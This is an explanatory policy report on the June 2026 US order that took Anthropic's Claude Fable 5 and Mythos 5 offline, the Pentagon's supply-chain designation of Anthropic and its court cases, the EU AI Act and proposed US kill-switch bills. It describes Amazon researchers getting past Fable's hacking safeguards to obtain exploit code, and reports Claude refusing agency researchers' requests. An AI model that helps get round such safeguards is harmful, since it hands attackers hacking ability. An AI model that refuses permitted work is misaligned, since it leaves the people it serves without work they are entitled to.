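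## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

A government can get a hosted model switched off in an evening, whereas police can't easily find an image generator on somebody's home computer. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreigners from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone that evening. Both models were back within three weeks, after the company agreed to several narrower measures.

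### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release. Fable 5 therefore came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

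A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before other trusted partners received them. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable 5. Officials had approved the launch, according to a person close to the company cited in Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

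On Friday 12 June, officials contacted Anthropic about a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's hacking safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, says the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Its central requirement, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before it exported or transferred either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

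Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company turned off both models for all customers that evening and left its older ones running.

Over the weekend more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June to negotiate. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had first sought a voluntary fix and what would end the restrictions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the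 order struck down.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

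### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

The order was a broad ban even as written, since it covered most of the world's population whatever they used the models for. American citizens and permanent residents in the United States could lawfully have kept their access, but they lost it because Anthropic had, in its own words, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but it doesn't distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American colleague in the same office. Many requests also don't come directly from a person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, notes that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which may pass on requests from foreign employees or contractors. Anthropic would have had to know whose requests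 each of these systems was passing on. It faced criminal penalties for mistakes and had perhaps ninety minutes to act, so shutting everyone out was the only safe way to comply.

With more time, Anthropic could have restored access for many Americans by asking users for identity documents. But according to the company, the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and collecting their documents would create a privacy problem.

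A narrower measure can replace a ban only if somebody can carry it out in the time allowed. The WTO's necessity test similarly excludes alternatives that exist only in theory. The letter of 26 June met this requirement because it approved organisations. A provider can check a customer's name against a list, and the customer can control which of its staff log in. Since Anthropic could enforce this rule, officials no longer needed to exclude the foreign employees of approved organisations.

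Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. Lutnick had cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries would obtain the models. A Canadian hospital's security team posed no such risk, but a Russian agent using an American accomplice's account might have passed a nationality check.

The order also applied to Anthropic's staff, so it could have barred some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a rule locks most engineers at the leading American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70% of the technical staff were born abroad. Their argument overstates the effect because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover.

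### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but no earlier letter had been nearly this broad.

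The letter relied on two legal powers. One lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in certain countries. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said that is-informed letters don't need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026). His answer works better for is-informed letters than for the power to control emerging technologies. The four House members had read the 2018 act as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies such a technology.

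Both powers apply to exports, and it is disputed whether an export took place. A person using Fable sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. That January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls did not cover it.

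The government could reply by invoking the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Officials could argue that access to a model amounts to release because a rival can use the model's answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would work. The rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. Distillation is also a slow and imperfect way to recover what the provider has kept private.

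The other reply is that particular answers are exports. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. This theory avoids the problem that the weights never move, but it supports a much narrower order. To justify blocking harmless answers too, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal argument would then depend on how serious Amazon's finding was.

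No court ruled on the order, because Legion LegalTech dropped its suit once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). BIS could therefore send the same kind of letter again, with no ruling for or against it. Export rules exempt widely disseminated software, an exemption that probably protects published weights better than hosted access, so a company that keeps its model behind filters may be more exposed to such an order than one that lets anyone download it.

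### How dangerous the bypass was

Amazon's researchers used prompts that got past Fable's filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Sacks said the result gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, described the flaws as minor and already known. It said the government had given it only spoken evidence. By 30 June, the company had run the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's weaker Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic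 tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, from its least capable line.

If these results are right, the substitution share for what Amazon demonstrated was close to 1, and taking Fable offline prevented almost none of it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Someone else might have obtained more with the same method. Officials had some reason to fear this, because Fable is Mythos 5 with filters in front of it, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

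The order's value therefore depends on how likely somebody was to widen the gap before Anthropic closed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nineteen days of free public access to Mythos-level hacking would cause 1,000 units of harm. The order then prevented 50 units of expected harm if the chance of a bypass that wide was 5%, but only one unit if the chance was 0.1%. The government gave no public estimate. Anthropic's main evidence for a low figure is that its own teams and outside testers, including the American and British governments, together spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking tasks. That is reassuring, but the same testing hadn't led Anthropic to close the gap that Amazon reported within three days of the launch.

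Anthropic also argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new. AI Village, a security research group that had helped draft the protest letter, agreed in *On Fable and Export Controls* that no language model can resist every bypass. The government could answer that it doesn't need to demand perfection from everyone. A filter matters more when its model can do something that others can't, so Fable might reasonably have to meet a higher standard than GPT-5.5, but officials would then need to say what that standard is.

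The reason for including Mythos 5 in the order is less clear. Mythos 5 already had fewer filters, and its main protection was that Anthropic chose who could use it. A way around Fable 5's filters didn't weaken that protection. The government therefore shut down trusted access, an existing narrower measure, along with the public model. Two weeks later, it restored access to Mythos 5 first.

### What replaced the order

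Lutnick lifted the controls in return for commitments from Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports from his letter that the company agreed to look actively for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

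The only measure with a published result is a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user is told and Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, researchers from the government's testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

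That percentage measures how well the classifier stops one known technique, and it may not hold for others. An attacker can also keep trying the known technique. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and monitoring is meant to catch repeated attempts. Since launch, the company has kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate such cases, which reduces those customers' privacy.

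The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Anthropic had already designed its filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones got through.

The new classifier and the shutdown look worthwhile on much the same assumption about the risk, which is awkward for Anthropic's side of the argument. If Amazon's technique gave people only what they could already get from weaker models, blocking it does little to protect anyone and gives users some extra refusals. If the technique was a real danger, the classifier is valuable, but so was an urgent response of some kind.

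Anthropic also promised the government earlier and wider access to new models and their safeguards, with company engineers available during the tests. Officials had already tested Fable before its launch. With more time they might find more flaws, but the June tests show that a model can pass government review and still have a gap that somebody else finds within days. Faster reporting of new bypasses, which Anthropic also promised, is more relevant to that problem.

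The company is drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The first criterion applies the idea of marginal risk to a bypass instead of a model release. An agreed scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, beyond general descriptions of severity. Its weakness is that the companies writing it will have their own products rated by it.

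It isn't known whether Anthropic would have made these changes without the shutdown. Sacks says the company had refused to act and the order forced it to, while Anthropic says officials acted on a misunderstanding before showing it written evidence. A milder option was to route all of Fable's security-related requests to Opus 4.8 until the gap was closed. That would have kept Fable available for everything else, but it would have relied on the same kind of filter that Amazon's researchers had just bypassed.

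The government accepted these measures in place of the order, but that doesn't show they protect as well. Nobody has published a count of the attacks either has prevented. Nineteen days is also too short to learn much from, especially when the concern is a single rare, serious attack. Officials may have decided that the risk was now acceptable, or that keeping a leading American product offline had become too damaging. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile, and such a quick reversal is weak evidence about safety in either direction.

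### Vetted users

Trusted access works better for hacking risks than for most others because attackers and defenders send similar requests, and checking a user's identity and job gives the provider information that isn't in the prompt. OpenAI has a similar programme that offers vetted security teams GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*, this model is no more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5 but refuses fewer legitimate tasks.

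Limiting access to approved organisations protects against most outsiders nearly as well as a ban, because they can't log in. An attacker would need a stolen account or a colluding employee at an approved organisation. Both are plausible with more than 100 organisations on the June list, some of them presumably very large, and how often either happens isn't public. With hosted access, the provider can at least notice strange behaviour and close the account.

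Limiting access to a list of approved organisations hurts defenders who aren't on it. AI Village points out that independent developers, many of them not American, maintain much of the software everyone relies on. Officials approved only US organisations on 26 June, so Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners had to wait. Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to Mythos 5.

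The trusted-access programmes have since grown. Anthropic now offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and security teams can apply for advanced hacking abilities on its ordinary models. For a hacking-capable model, trusted access mainly gives approved defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers can download something comparable. They have roughly four to seven months, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones at hacking by about that long.

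### What the shutdown cost

AI Village argued that the order did American security more harm than good, because programmers use these models to repair flaws before criminals can exploit them. The argument is sound in principle, but nobody has measured the loss. It is also in some tension with Anthropic's evidence, because if older models could do everything Amazon demonstrated, defenders could still use them for the same work in June. Defenders lost only what Fable and Mythos did better than Opus 4.8, which for Mythos was probably a lot.

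Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut off their access overnight. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned at that month's G7 summit of the damage if the United States could suddenly "turn off the switch". Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and promoted it as a model any business could run on its own machines.

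Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. The advertising may have been, but training a leading model takes longer than a day, so Z.ai's model must have been nearly ready beforehand. Any customer who switched to a downloaded model still moved from a service with monitoring and filters to a model whose safeguards users can remove. That could offset some of any protection the order gave against hacking.

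### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI faced similar restrictions two weeks after Anthropic. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying it had told the government which partners were participating. It also objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

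The GPT-5.6 restriction was much narrower than the June order. It came before the launch, so no existing customer lost access, and it lasted under two weeks. The government was already fighting with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company. The GPT-5.6 restriction weakens the suspicion that the June order was simply punishment, although the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic very differently. It is unknown whether the delay protected anyone.

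Several writers concluded that the United States now has a licensing system for leading AI models in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and Lee (2026) made it three days later in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fullest version. It argues that the government now decides what requirements a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, although no single step amounts to licensing. Companies have also seen from Anthropic's case what can happen if they refuse.

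Kessler came close to confirming the threat. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools" at its disposal to limit a model's spread.

For the largest American developers of hosted models, "licensing in practice" seems a fair description, even though the executive order disclaims licensing and no general rule forbids a company from releasing a model without approval. The government has openly restricted two developers, and it let both go ahead within weeks. OpenAI could have refused, but the government might then have used an untested legal power against the launch, and a company with hundreds of millions of customers can't easily take that risk.

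The arrangement lacks most of what makes a licensing system tolerable. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covers. Without published criteria or deadlines, the process would be vulnerable in court if judges treated it as a prior restraint. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether officials considered a milder measure before choosing a stronger one.

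The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before it suspends a public model. The government would have to send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless there was new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened the Fable shutdown, which ended on day nineteen, but the written finding might have. Officials would have had to explain why they were withdrawing Fable over its ability to find flaws that, by Anthropic's account, several weaker models could also find.

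Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the detailed tests classified, much as encryption exporters once knew the permitted key length. But hacking ability is harder to measure than key length, and a developer who knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the limit. The public threshold would therefore have to be a rough measure, such as computing power, and the government would use the secret tests to decide hard cases.

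## Laws that require narrower steps first: the Pentagon and Anthropic, the EU AI Act and new US bills

When the Commerce Department took Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026, it didn't publish an explanation of why a milder measure would have failed. Some laws require officials to give such an explanation before they act. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Secretary of Defense keep a risky supplier out of sensitive military computer systems. He must first find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and he must tell Congress which ones he considered and why he rejected them. In March 2026 the government used this law against Anthropic in a contract dispute. The two lawsuits that followed give some idea of how effective such a requirement is.

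### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, began using a version called Claude Gov. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

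On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused, and the government took three measures of very different breadth. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation the same afternoon and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he signed the formal designation under section 3252 and a similar law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It barred Anthropic's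 products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

Hegseth's announcement came closest to a broad ban. Under it, a firm that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this. The formal designation was more like the bans on using DeepSeek on government devices, because it limited what one department bought and did not restrict the public's access to Claude. The courts were therefore comparing a fairly narrow measure with even narrower ones.

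### What else the department could have done

The simplest alternative was for the department to stop using Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. She wrote that if the department was concerned about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

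The department could have removed most of the risk it described by ending its own use of Claude, but some contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the department. It could have added a clause to sensitive contracts forbidding this. It could also have tried to debar Anthropic, which is the usual way to exclude a contractor and gives the company notice and a chance to respond. Lin pointed to a rule that stops contractors from giving a debarred company any subcontract worth more than $45,000, but the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. If the ordinary version of Claude counts as one, debarment would have restricted contractors less than her ruling suggests.

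The department could also have kept Claude and relied on testing. Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's case, had at first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it can't access a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". But the department and its cloud providers test each new version, and the department decides when to install it. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but that is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than others'.

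The designation probably protected the department only slightly more than ending the contracts and adding clauses would have. It mainly let the department reach all its contractors at once without amending each agreement, and nobody has published an estimate of how much risk that removed. The department also gave itself about six months to remove Claude, which suggests that it didn't expect sabotage soon. The department could reply that removing a working tool during a war is also risky.

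### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Nothing in the record, including the memo, discussed a less intrusive measure. Hegseth had stated several times that none was available, but Lin called these statements boilerplate and inferred that Hegseth had never made the reasoned determination the law requires. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees also left out the required discussion of alternatives. The government's lawyer conceded that omission in court, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

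The government argued that these lapses were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

Anthropic would almost certainly have won without this point. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, not a company that openly insists on contract terms. The missing comparison was a secondary ground, as was the fact that the wrong official had written the risk assessment.

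If this procedural error had been the only fault, the ruling might have helped Anthropic much less. Lin noted that in earlier cases with purely procedural errors, the federal appeals court in Washington had sent designations back to the agency without cancelling them. The same outcome here would have let Hegseth keep the designation in force while his staff wrote the missing pages.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

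Anthropic challenged the FASCSA designation separately in that appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. In April the judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during a conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

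Hegseth had made the same finding about less intrusive measures under FASCSA, and this time the D.C. Circuit upheld it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out the majority's reasons. Anthropic had argued that the designation hurt it more than an ordinary termination would, because it branded the company a security threat. The majority doubted this, since Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. They also thought that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged its reputation just as much. They accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow, costly and uncertain review of each system that used Claude.

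These reasons do little to show whether a milder measure would have protected as well. The points about reputation concern the harm to Anthropic. The "clean break" is relevant to protection, because a long review could leave a faulty system running, and officials can consider delay and cost when deciding whether a measure is "reasonably available". But instead of reviewing every system, the department could have ended all its own contracts with Anthropic on the same day. That would also have been a clean break, except for what contractors were using.

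The department had also skipped procedures that FASCSA requires before a designation. The majority called this harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In its later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority reasoned that earlier process "would not have affected" the Secretary's decision. That reasoning is nearly the opposite of Lin's approach. If judges applied it to a duty to consider alternatives, the duty would have the least effect when an official had already made up his mind, which is when it is most needed.

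Here too, the result depended mainly on another question, the meaning of "supply chain risk". FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that description, whatever the company's motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' requests at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a planned military operation. The judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might fail in the same way.

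Lin had given the same incidents much less weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the operation. The appeals court was reviewing only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

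Judge Henderson dissented and would have limited FASCSA to hostile or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's terms "or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority didn't dispute Lin's reading of section 3252, so both rulings can stand.

For now, a permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for it. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's products, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November,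 according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The EU AI Act's steps

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. It gives the European Commission a series of powers, from mild to severe, which the Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026:

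1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it suspects a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It can require access through an API or to the source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to meet its legal duties. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
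4. The same article lets it restrict the model's availability, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

Before step 3 or 4, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If a company whose model poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

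The EU AI Act doesn't require the Commission to try milder measures before withdrawal, even though the measures look like a sequence of steps. Article 93 lists withdrawal beside the milder measures and says only that the Commission may act "where necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises concern before it can order mitigation, but withdrawal has no specific condition of this kind.

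The proportionality test described earlier fills much of this gap, because it binds the Commission even where a statute doesn't repeat it. If a filter would reduce a risk as much as a recall would, the developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the recall. But judges usually give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions, so the Commission would probably lose only if its choice were plainly excessive. The Commission must also give its reasons and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, it can act first and hear from the company promptly afterwards.

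No order restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission may have taken the first step, a request for information, which it doesn't have to announce. Models on the EU market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The full sequence of steps is therefore untested, and it is unclear how long the Commission would take to reach the last one in an emergency.

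The powers extend to open-weight models, but the last step is much less effective for them because it doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Nearly all the protection would have to come from the earlier steps, and those would have to happen before publication. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations or is certain to reach it. That can give some warning, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an evaluation before publishing the model.

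### The bills in Congress

Four American bills would create new powers to stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts, which would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

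| Bill | Power to stop a model | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | No release without federal approval | Checks by independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Tests by government evaluators inside the company, against federal standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Government can block a dangerous model | Checks by independent organisations, with no binding federal standards |
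| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | A reported incident, then consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials |

*Summarised from Hashim and colleagues and Broadband Breakfast. The SAFE AI Act's emergency halts would not have to wait for the tests.*

Neither of these accounts mentions a duty like section 3252's to rule out milder measures before blocking a model. Under the MONITOR Act, a model could not be released until the government approved it, so its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For published weights, this licensing system would revive the dispute over prior restraint. The FRONTIER Act lacks binding standards, so a court would have little to measure a refusal against.

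The SAFE AI Act comes closest to offering a graduated set of measures. Besides blocking a release, the government could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or require a given level of human oversight. The bill's sponsors call its power to halt models a "targeted emergency authority" for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But that power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the milder measures would not take effect for 18 months.

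The AI Kill Switch Act offers a choice between a slowdown and a shutdown. Even a slowdown could affect every user, whereas limiting a model to vetted organisations would leave those organisations with full service. Consultation is also a weaker check than a written comparison, because the officials consulted don't have to say whether a narrower measure would work. The bill's main limit is that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". This may exclude a bypass that researchers find on purpose, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable.

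This bill is poorly suited to published weights. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away might never reach that income. If it did, it would have to keep the ability to shut the system down, but nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. The only way to comply might be to keep the weights private, so a bill about emergencies could act as a broad ban on publication for the largest companies. The effect of the other three bills on open weights depends largely on whether they define publishing weights as a release.

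A separate Senate draft from September provides most clearly for court review. It would let the government block an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The developer would have to sue, whereas the safeguards American courts require when officials license speech make the government go to court. The draft might therefore need changing if judges treated weights as speech.

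None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, but in late November it was still in committee.

### What a duty to compare is worth

Judges are poorly placed to decide whether testing an AI model would protect an army as well as removing it would. Section 3252 raised an easier question, whether Hegseth had considered any alternative at all, which Lin could answer by reading the file. The best argument for writing a duty to consider alternatives into the new bills is that a court can enforce it without second-guessing officials about secret or technical risks.

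The duty does little to constrain an official who takes a little more care. If Hegseth had added two paragraphs dismissing debarment as too slow and testing as unreliable, Lin would have had much less to object to. The D.C. Circuit might have accepted even less. A written comparison also has limited value if nobody knows how well either measure works, because officials can just assert that the milder one is worse.

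A short comparison of alternatives needn't cause much delay, which is the usual objection to requiring one. Michael dated his memo 2 March, the first working day after the designation was announced, and another page on alternatives would hardly have delayed it. The objection is serious if a model is already helping people attack hospitals, but FASCSA already lets the Secretary act before giving notice when national security is urgent. Hegseth used that exception while allowing months for Claude's removal, which shows how easily an emergency exception can become routine.

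For a hosted model, a law could allow an immediate shutdown but require officials to produce the comparison within a few days. If they didn't, the order would lapse. The Atlantic Council's proposal after the Fable shutdown works much the same way. For an open-weight model, the equivalent would be a short hold on publication while officials compare the options.

A law could also make it harder for officials to rely on boilerplate by letting the company propose alternatives and requiring officials to answer each one. WTO trade disputes already work roughly like this. Under such a law, Anthropic could have proposed a contract clause, further tests or a supervised move to another supplier, and a judge could have checked whether each proposal got a reasoned reply. Hegseth had threatened the designation in advance, but the formal notice reached Anthropic the day after he signed it. The company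 then had thirty days to appeal a measure already in force, and it saw the department's detailed reasons only after it sued.

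## Chinese open-weight models in the United States in 2026

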